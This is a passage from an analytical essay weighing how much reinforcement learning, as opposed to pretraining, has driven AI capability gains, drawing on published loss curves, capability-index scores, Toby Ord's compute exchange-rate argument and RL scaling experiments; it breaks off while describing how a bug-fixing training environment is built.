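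Anthropic measures the loss on its own code, so the height of its curve can't be compared with that of OpenAI's. One company's code may be more repetitive and so easier to predict. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's article, says that only the slopes can be compared. Even that comparison is rough, because easily predicted text leaves less room for improvement.

Differences in training data matter too. A laboratory that puts more code into pretraining will get a lower loss on code, even if the model is no better at anything else. Pachocki gives GPT-2 and GPT-3 as examples of models whose ability to predict code is a poor measure of their general ability, because of what they were trained on.

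The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can also change the figure. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into 5 per cent fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code exactly as well as before has the same total loss spread over fewer tokens, so its average loss per token rises from 0.91 to 0.96.

Two laboratories can avoid these problems by using the same text and tokenizer. Microsoft did this with OpenAI's permission. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 base model, close to that of the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He suggested that laboratories with different tokenizers report bits per byte of text instead of loss per token.

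### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan compared the losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI publishes. Both indices combine results from many benchmarks into one score. The statistical model behind ECI assigns an ability to each AI model and a difficulty to each benchmark. The predicted score is higher the further the ability exceeds the difficulty. The abilities and difficulties are the values that best fit all the results together.

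The Chinese technology site IT之家 and oaoage both reported the figures. The loss listed for a reasoning model such as o1 is the loss of its base model.

| | Pretraining loss | AECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
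| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

The base models of GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting OpenAI's code, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI released the two models 11 months apart. Epoch AI found that the best non-reasoning models have improved by about 6 ECI points a year, and at that rate a 22-point gain would take more than three and a half years.

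Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o gives a rough estimate of how much pretraining improves scores, since both answer without a long chain of thought. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower and its score was 10 points higher, or about 3.6 points for every 0.01 of loss. At that rate, OpenAI would have needed a base model with a loss of about 0.84 to gain 22 points through pretraining alone. The loss of OpenAI's base models fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities. So the same gain from pretraining would have taken nearly three years.

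This estimate depends on a single pair of models and assumes that each 0.01 reduction in loss adds the same number of points. That assumption is probably wrong. Pachocki points out that the loss can't fall to zero, because some of the code is inherently unpredictable, and he expects smaller reductions to bring larger gains in ability as the loss nears its minimum. Nobody knows what that minimum is. If it were 0.60, going from 0.904 to 0.876 would remove 9 per cent of the removable loss, and the same reduction from 0.80 would remove 14 per cent.

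The index has errors of its own. Epoch AI independently scored o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1, compared with 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* also found that the scores of earlier models shifted slightly when Anthropic changed its benchmarks, going from 25 evaluations to 11. The 3-point difference between Claude 3.5 and 3.6 Sonnet may therefore mean little, but the 22-point difference is far too large for these errors to explain.

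So pretraining loss missed most of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. It doesn't follow that reinforcement learning caused all of it.

### What else differed between the models

The most obvious difference is that GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 answer more or less directly, while o1 and o3 may write thousands of tokens of reasoning first. Some of their lead therefore comes from inference compute, which users pay for with every answer. Reinforcement learning still deserves some credit for this part of the lead, because the models learned to make good use of a long chain of thought largely through that training. But the scores compare answers that used very different amounts of compute.

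Anthropic released Claude 3.6 Sonnet, an upgrade of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before the company offered an extended reasoning mode. If the upgrade's 3-point gain is real, it came from something other than long reasoning. The larger gain, 7 points, came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which introduced that mode.

The expert demonstrations that models imitate may also have improved. *The sample efficiency black hole*, a June 2026 essay, argues that AI has progressed mainly through more and better data. It describes reinforcement learning as a way to produce such data from the model's own successful attempts. Since this only works if the model sometimes succeeds, laboratories also pay experts to write out solutions and explain their reasoning, with hundreds of experts or more for each skill by the essay's estimate. If that is right, reinforcement learning and imitation of experts have grown together, and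 the figures for finished models can't show how much each contributed.

A model may also have learned from a larger one. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* discussed a report by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had used Claude 3.5 Opus, a large model it had trained but not released, to write training data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help score Sonnet's outputs. Anthropic had a commercial reason to do this, since moving the large model's abilities into a smaller one would let it sell them for much less. It charged $75 per million output tokens for the older Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

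SemiAnalysis hinted that OpenAI was doing the same with a large model called Orion, which it later released as GPT-4.5. If so, OpenAI's smaller models got some of their ability from GPT-4.5's pretraining, although their own pretraining losses didn't reflect it. The matched comparison would then attribute to reinforcement learning some gains that came from pretraining.

The stages of training aren't sharply separated either. Laboratories often follow pretraining with mid-training, in which the model still predicts the next token but on a smaller, selected set of texts such as mathematics, code and worked solutions. If a laboratory measures the loss before this stage, any ability gained from mid-training will look as though it came from reinforcement learning. Two base models with the same loss on OpenAI's code may still differ in other ways, such as how much mathematics they know.

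A better harness can also raise a model's benchmark score without any further training. A harness is the program that runs a model through a task and connects it to tools such as a terminal. Raschka says that pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply the knowledge.

Finally, the benchmarks may favour what reinforcement learning does best. Benchmarks usually need answers that are easy to mark, and RLVR needs them too. Developers can also collect training tasks that closely resemble popular tests. Epoch AI examined four measures of AI ability and found that three had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, but it warned that the acceleration may not extend to tasks that are hard to check. The 22-point gap could therefore accurately measure progress on benchmarks but exaggerate progress on other work.

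I'd be surprised if these factors explained most of the gap between GPT-4o and o1.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero made a large gain on AIME without any new demonstrations. But AIME is a single exam in math, a subject that suits reinforcement learning, and part of the gain came from longer answers.

Comparing trends gives a rough estimate of reinforcement learning's share. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best ECI score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models, according to Epoch AI. If progress without reasoning models would have been 6 points a year, they account for 8 of the 14 points, or 57 per cent. Reinforcement learning's true share could be higher, because non-reasoning models are also trained with it and can learn from text that reasoning models write. It could also be lower, because reasoning models use more inference compute and may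 have benefited from other improvements. These data support no estimate more precise than around half, with a large margin of error.

### Two ways to divide the credit

Pachocki argues that reinforcement learning elicits abilities that pretraining has created. He cites abilities that appeared as the loss fell. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could use a chain of thought productively, which led OpenAI to train models specifically for reasoning. On this account, reinforcement learning made reasoning models possible only because pretraining had already produced a model that could reason a little.

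He explains the mathematics results of 2026 the same way. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and the groundbreaking results began when it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. OpenAI already had reasoning models during that time, so reinforcement learning on a weaker base model was evidently not enough.

This is good evidence that a better base model helped a great deal, but weaker evidence that it was the main cause, because OpenAI had presumably also improved its reinforcement learning by then. Pachocki gives no results for the 0.76 base model without reasoning training, which would be the natural comparison. He also says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, so the thresholds describe what happened rather than test a prediction.

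Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects that it leaves out the effects of later training. Judged by loss alone, GPT-4.5 is more advanced than o3, yet o3 scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's index. According to oaoage, Kaplan adds that developers can shift the loss itself by changing how they set up training or format the evaluation.

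Pachocki concedes that loss misses the gains from chain-of-thought reasoning. The remaining disagreement is largely about how to assign credit when two things work together. The OpenAI models fill three cells of a simple table:

| | Without reasoning training | With reasoning training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of about 0.90 | GPT-4o: 127 | o3: 149 |
| Loss of about 0.88 | GPT-4.5: 137 | unknown |

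If the two gains added up, GPT-4.5's base model with o3's reasoning training would score 127 + 10 + 22 = 159. Suppose instead that reinforcement learning works better on a better base model and the score is 165, which is 38 points above GPT-4o's 127. Counting pretraining's 10 points first leaves 28 for reinforcement learning, or 74 per cent of the total gain. Counting reinforcement learning's 22 points first makes its share 58 per cent. Both calculations are valid, so reinforcement learning's share depends on which gain is counted first.

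There is good reason to expect the gains to be larger in combination. The exploration limit implies that a model learns from reinforcement learning only on problems it sometimes solves, and a better base model sometimes solves harder problems, so it can learn from more of them. OpenAI's later GPT-5.5 has a base model with a loss similar to GPT-4.5's, but its other training had also advanced since o3, so its score wouldn't be a reliable value for the empty cell.

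Whether reinforcement learning sped up progress depends on how OpenAI's models compare with the models it would have had without reasoning training. This holds even if the training only elicited abilities the models already had. If an ability stays latent until reinforcement learning brings it out, nobody can use it before then.

### A flat stretch and a steep one

OpenAI's data fit a history in two periods. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.2 in late 2025, the loss hardly changed, except for GPT-4.5. The loss was about 0.91 for GPT-4, 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.902 for o3, and GPT-5.2 was still close to GPT-4. The average decline of 0.022 a year overstates the progress in this period because it includes the drop of about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

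AI capabilities improved faster during the same years. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024. The first reasoning models came out five months after the April date, so either that estimate is imprecise or something else had already begun to speed up progress. The two measures aren't fully independent evidence, since both rely on tasks that are easy to score.

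News reports from the time fit the idea that pretraining had stalled. Understanding AI cited reports by Bloomberg and The Information that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had been disappointed by recent large training runs. OpenAI's Orion improved on the company's earlier models, but by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. SemiAnalysis disputed this account for Anthropic and said that Claude 3.5 Opus had performed as well as expected for its size.

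Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss and found that it began to fall faster in February 2026. From then on it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast as before. At that rate, the reduction of 0.06 that would have matched o3's gain takes about five months instead of nearly three years.

Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automating the research. A commenter on the forum LessWrong gives a similar explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). By this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its computing power kept growing. Once it fixed the problem, around March 2026, it could use the accumulated improvements and computing power all at once. The fast decline would then partly reflect this backlog, and should slow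 once OpenAI has used the backlog up.

The loss figures alone can't show how much of the decline came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. Raschka would like to see the loss plotted against training compute, which would help separate the two. IT之家 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, and that many used far fewer, which hints that larger training runs weren't the only factor there.

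The history is based on 13 models from one company, scored on one sample of code. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has also studied the scaling of reinforcement learning, worries that the curve's shape comes from the way OpenAI measured it. One possible cause is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one splits code into fewer tokens, and OpenAI didn't correct for this, the flat stretch may hide real progress. With 5 per cent fewer tokens, the hidden improvement would be about 0.05, which is more than GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4o. OpenAI may also have put more code into pretraining in 2026, which would make the steep stretch overstate the gain in general ability.

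The sample of code is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. Testing every model on the same sample limits the problem, because an unusually hard passage raises the loss for all of them. These problems do little to weaken the comparison of GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which share a tokenizer and came out within a year of one another, but they cast more doubt on the claim that pretraining did not improve from 2023 to 2025.

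The evidence from the second period also does not show that reinforcement learning stopped mattering. In the first period, ability rose while the loss did not change, so the gain must have come from something the loss does not measure. In 2026, the base models improved while the laboratories continued to develop reinforcement learning, and no published pair of models separates the two effects.

Reinforcement learning may have sped up Anthropic's progress later than OpenAI's. In a late 2026 comment in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looked at each company's best ECI scores separately and found that the rate of improvement roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suggests that both changes may have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, which reached Anthropic a year or more after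 OpenAI. The usual explanation for Anthropic's change is that AI coding agents had begun to speed up research. If nostalgebraist is right, reinforcement learning was driving Anthropic's progress just when pretraining was picking up at OpenAI.

The Claude figures are some evidence against this. The rise from 130 to 140 at nearly constant loss took about eight months, from June 2024 to February 2025, or about 15 points a year. That is already as fast as the frontier moved after reasoning models arrived, though three models over eight months are weak evidence of a trend.

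Pretraining may have played a part at Anthropic too. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic credited human research for a large jump in ability with Claude Mythos Preview but kept the details secret. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic had scaled up or improved pretraining. METR had much better access when it studied the company's acceleration, but in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

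## How much more ability would more reinforcement learning compute buy?

Reinforcement learning can keep contributing to progress only if laboratories get a worthwhile gain from each further increase in compute. The first increases took very little compute because laboratories started with a tiny amount. In October 2025, Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* used OpenAI's own charts to argue that laboratories would soon be unable to scale up reinforcement learning with so little additional compute.

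### An exchange rate from two charts

OpenAI announced o1 with two charts of its accuracy on AIME, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and one against the compute used for inference. The horizontal axes are logarithmic and have no numbers, but Ord judged that each covers almost exactly a hundredfold range. Over that range, accuracy rose from about 33 to 66 per cent with more reinforcement learning compute, and from about 20 to 80 per cent with more inference compute.

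A tenfold increase in inference compute was therefore worth about 30 points, and a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning about 16. At half the slope, the climb from 20 to 80 per cent takes four tenfold increases instead of two, or 10,000 times the compute instead of 100 times. Ord's rule amounts to

equivalent increase in inference compute = √(increase in RL compute)

so ten times as much reinforcement learning does about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens.

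The 10,000 is a round number. A gain of 33 points per hundredfold increase in compute gives about 4,300. Points are also harder to gain near 0 and 100 per cent. Converting accuracy to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), accounts for this and gives about 11,000. A later chart, from the launch of o3, shows accuracy on another version of AIME rising from about 26 to 88 per cent over four tenfold increases in compute. The same two calculations give about 7,400 and 4,500, so the rule of thumb is reasonably accurate for this one exam.

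Ord also compared o1 with o3, for which OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning compute. As the rule predicts, o1 needs roughly three times as many tokens to match o3. Similarly, o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Ord says this would fit another tenfold increase for GPT-5, but he has no figure for GPT-5's reinforcement learning compute, so this second comparison can't test the rule.

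The evidence on inference compute is broader. Ord found a similar rise in scores from a hundredfold increase in inference compute with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another AIME test, and with several OpenAI models on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1. Some models' scores level off below 80 per cent on some tests.

To bring pretraining into the comparison, Ord used the jumps from GPT-1 to GPT-4, each of which took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Estimates by Jones (2021) and by Epoch AI suggest that a hundredfold increase in training compute does about as much as a thousandfold increase in inference compute. Squaring the thousand gives the figure for reinforcement learning:

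| Kind of compute | Increase needed to match one GPT generation |
| --- | --- |
| Pretraining | 100 times |
| Inference | 1,000 times |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,000,000 times |

Ord calls this an educated guess, and squaring it magnifies any error. If 300 times more inference compute were enough to match a GPT generation, the figure for reinforcement learning would drop to 90,000 times.

### Why the first gains were nearly free

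Ord estimates that by October 2025 the laboratories had already increased their reinforcement learning compute a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. They could do this because reinforcement learning started as a tiny share of that cost. The table sets the cost of pretraining at 1 and shows how the total changes when a laboratory multiplies its reinforcement learning compute by ten.

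| RL compute before the increase | Total before | Total after | Growth of the total bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% of pretraining | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.09 times |
| 10% of pretraining | 1.10 | 2.00 | 1.8 times |
| Equal to pretraining | 2.00 | 11.00 | 5.5 times |
| 10 times pretraining | 11.00 | 101.00 | 9.2 times |

By Ord's rule, the extra training in every row gives the same gain, about as much as tripling the length of each answer. In the top row, the laboratory pays 9 per cent more for training, but only once. Longer answers would instead triple the cost of running the model for as long as anyone used it, so a company with millions of users would obviously choose the training. The choice is much less clear by the third row.

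xAI's launch video for Grok 4, in July 2025, included a chart suggesting that the company had reached the third row. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not quite there but probably close. He expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability from a further tenfold increase, and after that no more cheap scaling. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 GPUs, the chips used for AI training. A millionfold increase would mean replacing each of those chips with five data centres of the same size, and then using five years of the world's electricity.

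That leaves longer answers as the main way to turn compute into results, and users pay for the extra length with every answer. A forum summary of the essay, *How well does RL scale*, adds that this lengthens AI timelines.

### What one reward can teach

There is a theoretical reason to expect reinforcement learning to be expensive. Suppose a model has to give a short answer and gets it right with probability p. If a trainer shows it the correct answer, as in imitation, it can learn up to −log₂(p) bits, which is a measure of how surprising the answer was. If the trainer only tells it whether it was right, it can learn at most

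−p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. At a success rate of one in a thousand, the correct answer is worth about 10 bits and the verdict about 0.011. The verdict is nearly always "wrong", which the model could have predicted.

| Success rate | Bits from the correct answer | Bits from pass or fail | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.00018 | 92,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.011 | 870 |
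| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.081 | 82 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.47 | 7 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.3 |

The gap closes as the model improves. At a success rate of one half, the model learns as much from the verdict as from the correct answer, and above that it learns more from the verdict. But models don't move through success rates evenly, so reinforcement learning doesn't have the advantage for half of training. If each tenfold improvement takes roughly the same amount of compute, as the scaling laws for pretraining suggest, then going from one in 100,000 to one in ten takes four equal amounts of compute, and at the end the model still learns seven times as much from the correct answer as from the verdict. Reinforcement learning is therefore competitive only late in training, after another method has produced most of the improvement.

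The early part is also noisy, because the few lucky attempts produce large updates.

Longer responses widen the gap between reinforcement learning and pretraining. A reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens before it gets a single verdict, whereas pretraining gives feedback on every token. OpenAI reported a loss of 0.904 for GPT-4o on code, which is about 1.3 bits per token on average, so 10,000 tokens carry about 13,000 bits, compared with at most one bit for the verdict. Ord similarly estimates that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth of the information that pretraining gets from the same amount of computation.

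These figures are upper limits on the amount of information, and they don't measure how useful it is. Many of the 13,000 bits describe unimportant details, such as which of two equally good variable names a programmer chose. A verdict on a hard problem directly concerns what the developer wants the model to do, and published text seldom records how its author found and fixed mistakes. A few bits can also improve a model a lot if they change the right choices. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, changing the base model's choices at about 4 per cent of positions recovered most of the gain from GRPO.

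The calculation also implies that there is no fixed exchange rate between pretraining and reinforcement learning. If better pretraining raises the success rate on a set of problems from one in a thousand to one in ten, the model can learn about 41 times as much from each attempt. Developers can get some of the same benefit by choosing problems of suitable difficulty. Self-play in board games provides it automatically, because an equal opponent keeps the success rate near one half. The slope in OpenAI's charts would probably have been different with other base models or training problems.

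### A curve with a ceiling

Ord had to work from charts with their numbers removed. Researchers at Meta and several universities ran the experiment directly. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on training runs, most of them with a model of 8 billion parameters learning to solve maths problems. Every 100 steps they measured the share of correct answers on 1,000 problems they had kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. They found that the results fit an S-shaped curve:

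R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent so far, R₀ is the share of correct answers at the start, and A is the ceiling that this share approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

With B set to 1 for illustration, the model makes the following progress:

| Compute | Share of the total gain |
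| --- | --- |
| One tenth of C_mid | 9% |
| C_mid | 50% |
| 10 times C_mid | 91% |
| 100 times C_mid | 99% |

The first two tenfold increases in compute bring 41 points each, and the third brings 8. The middle of this curve looks nearly straight on a logarithmic chart. Ord suspected that OpenAI's data points came from the middle of a similar curve. If so, extending his straight line overestimates the gains from more reinforcement learning, at least for one model trained on one set of problems.

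Khatri and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extending the curve to 100,000. The rest of the run followed the curve closely. They did the same with a larger model, a version of Meta's Llama 4, fitting the formula to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicting up to 45,000. Such predictions can help a developer decide whether to finish an expensive run. But they extend the curve by a factor of two or three, and Ord's conclusion depends on how the curve behaves over a factor of a million.

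They also changed parts of the training method to see which parameters of the curve moved:

| Mostly moves the ceiling (A) | Mostly changes how fast the model gets there |
| --- | --- |
| The formula for the update | How writing attempts and updating the model overlap |
| Numerical precision in the model's last layer | How the method scales the advantages |
| Batch size | The order of the training problems |
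| Size of the model | Penalties for long answers |

Numerical precision has a surprisingly large effect. Some GPUs generate the model's attempts while others calculate the updates, and because they run different software, they give slightly different probabilities for the same token. Each update uses the ratio of those two probabilities, so small rounding errors distort the update. Calculating the last layer with 32-bit numbers raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, a level the old version would not have reached with any amount of extra compute, according to its fitted curve.

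Some methods that did better on a small compute budget had lower performance ceilings. A laboratory that compares methods only in short runs may therefore choose the wrong one for a long run. It could then conclude that reinforcement learning has stopped working when the problem is the method it chose.

The curve looks quite unlike the power laws that describe pretraining, which usually have the form

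loss = E + k × C^(−α)

where E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and k and α are constants. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the rest. There is no slow start and no midpoint, and the curve never goes flat on a logarithmic chart of the removable loss.

Some of this difference comes from what the researchers measured. A share of correct answers can't exceed 100 per cent, so it must eventually flatten even if the underlying ability keeps growing. Khatri and colleagues chose the S-curve partly for that reason, and partly because it gave more stable fits than a power law. Far beyond C_mid, the S-curve also resembles a power law, because the distance left to its ceiling is roughly (A − R₀) × (C_mid/C)^B.

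A ceiling of 0.61, however, is well below the maximum of 1, so the limits of the scale don't explain it. The formula applies to a fixed model and fixed training data. Khatri and colleagues added compute by training the model repeatedly on the same 52,000 or so problems, and a model can presumably learn only so much from one set. The ceiling in this study therefore partly reflects the limits of its problem set. Whether laboratories can find enough new problems is a separate question. The larger model had a substantially higher ceiling, so pretraining also increases what reinforcement learning can achieve.

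### What Ord's charts leave out

Ord's estimate of the slope for reinforcement learning relies on two charts from one company, both about AIME, an exam of short maths problems. AIME may be a poor measure of what more training is worth, because its problems are short and scores can't exceed 100 per cent. Reliability compounds over long tasks. A rise from 99 to 99.9 per cent per step adds less than a point on a one-step test, but it raises success on a 100-step task from 37 to 90 per cent. Developers now train models mainly to be agents, and for agents a late tenfold increase in compute could be worth much more than its effect on AIME suggests.

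The estimate also applies to a fixed, or nearly fixed, method. It gives the compute needed to go further along one curve, whereas Khatri and colleagues moved to a higher curve by changing the number format in one layer. Ord doubts that other companies were scaling notably better than OpenAI in 2025, since their models were about equally good. That seems fair for the time, but it doesn't show how much room for improvement was left.

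A more basic disagreement is whether the gains from longer reasoning should be credited to reinforcement learning or to inference. Ord's earlier essay, *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference*, attributes most of the gain from reasoning models to the extra computation they use when answering. In his example, reinforcement learning helped somewhat with the length of the reasoning held constant, but it helped much more by letting the model make good use of chains of thought about 30 times as long. He counts this larger gain as a gain from inference.

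One could just as well credit reinforcement learning with the gain from extra tokens, since the model learned in training to use them well. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* takes roughly this view, describing o1's reasoning training as a major algorithmic innovation that raised performance without much more training compute.

Both descriptions fit the same facts, but they are useful for different questions. Ord's is better for estimating the cost of running a model, because 30 times as many tokens cost about 30 times as much however the model learned to use them. For questions about what AI can do, and when, it makes more sense to credit the training, because the ability wouldn't exist without it. Ord says that enabling longer reasoning may be reinforcement learning's most important legacy for language models. His stronger claim, that longer reasoning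 gives a model more time without making it more intelligent, is harder to defend, because a person who learns to check their work and abandon a bad approach has become better at mathematics, even if they now take longer.

### Its share of the training budget

How soon the gains that need little extra compute run out depends on how much of the compute budget reinforcement learning already takes. Laboratories rarely publish this share, and the figures from 2025 vary greatly.

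DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the best-documented case. Khatri and colleagues report that its reinforcement learning used 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75 per cent of its pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* cites Ege Erdil's estimate that reinforcement learning for the finished R1 cost about $1 million, when leading laboratories often spent tens of millions on pretraining. Epoch AI expected much better results soon, because the laboratories could raise such a small budget by a few orders of magnitude.

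Reasoning training typically took between 10²³ and 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that a computer performs in training, according to *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, a 2025 news report in The Decoder on another Epoch AI analysis. The largest training runs at the time, such as the one for Grok 3, took more than 10²⁶. NVIDIA used about 140,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 10²³ FLOP, for the reasoning phase of its Llama-Nemotron Ultra, and Microsoft used less than 10²⁰ for Phi-4-reasoning. These numbers aren't strictly comparable, because some companies include supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions and others may not.

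Grok 4 is at the other end. According to xAI's chart, its reinforcement learning used about as much compute as its pretraining, which would be about half of the total.

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* sketched what would happen if jumps like the one from o1 to o3 continued. Frontier training compute was growing about fourfold a year. If reinforcement learning compute starts at 1 per cent of frontier training compute and grows tenfold every five months, it catches up after about 13 months. From then on it can grow only as fast as total training compute. So Ord and Epoch AI agree that the fastest growth had to end soon, but Epoch AI was less pessimistic about what would follow, because better algorithms could still bring rapid gains after compute growth slowed.

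### Better methods on the same budget

Compute figures that Anthropic released more than a year after Ord's essay suggest that better algorithms produced much of the recent progress. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the year's Claude models used under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家, he explained that many of the recent gains came from improved algorithms and not only from more compute. He expects progress to speed up further as AI does more of the algorithms research, even if training runs don't get much larger.

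The total apparently includes reinforcement learning. McCandlish confirmed this on social media, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" allows for exceptions, so the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, and probably Opus 5.5 could have too. The disclosure therefore limits how much reinforcement learning could have gone into most Claude models, but it doesn't include reinforcement learning's share for any of them and may not apply to the strongest.

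Even so, these compute figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that sheer quantity of reinforcement learning drove progress in 2026. Ord put the pretraining of models in o3's generation at about 10²⁵ operations. If reinforcement learning added a tenth of that for o3, as in one of his examples, then a model trained with under 10²⁶ operations in total had less than 100 times as much reinforcement learning as o3. By Ord's conversion, a hundredfold increase is equivalent to a third of a GPT generation. And if xAI built Grok 4 on a base model as large as Grok 3's, Grok 4's reinforcement learning alone used more compute in 2025 than the entire training of most Claude models released in 2026.

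Ord's arithmetic could still be right, because he estimated how much ability more compute would add with the methods of 2025, and Anthropic seems to have made much of its progress by changing the methods. But his conclusion that developers may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence looks much weaker now. It relied on pretraining having stalled, which was true when he wrote, according to OpenAI's figures. Four months later, OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall about seven times as fast as before.

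The Chinese technology site 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists figures from Kaplan's article that help to show whether training after pretraining was still paying off in 2026. AECI is Anthropic's combined benchmark score, and the loss is for Anthropic's own code:

| | Pretraining loss | AECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
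| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

From Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.1 in August, the score rose by 4.7 points though the loss barely moved. The score rose by about the same amount, 4.8 points, from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, when the loss fell more than five times as much. So something other than a lower loss was still adding ability quickly in the summer of 2026, at about 28 points a year if the two-month rate held. Reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate, but the same doubts apply as with GPT-4o and o3, because Anthropic may have changed other things too.

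OpenAI's data suggest the same thing. 机器之心 reports METR's finding that the rise in the company's ECI scores did not speed up nearly as much as the fall in its pretraining loss. This makes any fixed rate for converting pretraining into ability look unreliable, including the one behind Ord's figure of a million.

Kaplan has a different reason to think reinforcement learning can go further. He objects to limiting pretraining loss because laboratories would respond by training smaller base models much harder with reinforcement learning. At Ord's exchange rate that would be impractical, since making up for a tenfold cut in pretraining would take a thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning. Kaplan evidently expects a much better return. He is arguing for a policy, but he also has access to Anthropic's own training results, which Ord doesn't have.

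Neither Kaplan nor McCandlish says how much of the algorithmic progress was in pretraining and how much in reinforcement learning. Nesov guesses that new pretraining methods in 2026 were worth about as much as tripling compute. By Ord's exchange rate, a laboratory would need about 27 times as much reinforcement learning compute to get the same gain, so a modest improvement in pretraining could outweigh a large increase in reinforcement learning. But a better base model makes each reinforcement learning attempt more informative, so some of the gain from better pretraining would appear during reinforcement learning.

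Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ operations. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need large amounts of it. On a smaller scale, Khatri and colleagues used 100,000 GPU-hours for their largest run and some 300,000 more for other runs, mostly to find out which methods were worth scaling up.

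## Will laboratories run out of tasks that can be checked?

Reinforcement learning needs a supply of problems as well as compute. Reusing one set of maths problems probably held back the model in Khatri and colleagues' experiment. To improve its models further this way, a laboratory needs new problems that the models can sometimes solve and that it can score.

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, call creating such tasks a key bottleneck. They cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. Interviewees put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000, so $1 billion spent entirely on tasks would buy between 500,000 and 5 million.

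### How an environment works

Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at fixing bugs.

1. The developer finds a bug that somebody has already fixed in a real project, and copies the code as it was just before the fix.
2. The code goes into a container, a sealed package that behaves the same way on any machine, along with an operating system and the tools a programmer would use.
3. The developer writes a prompt that describes the bug.
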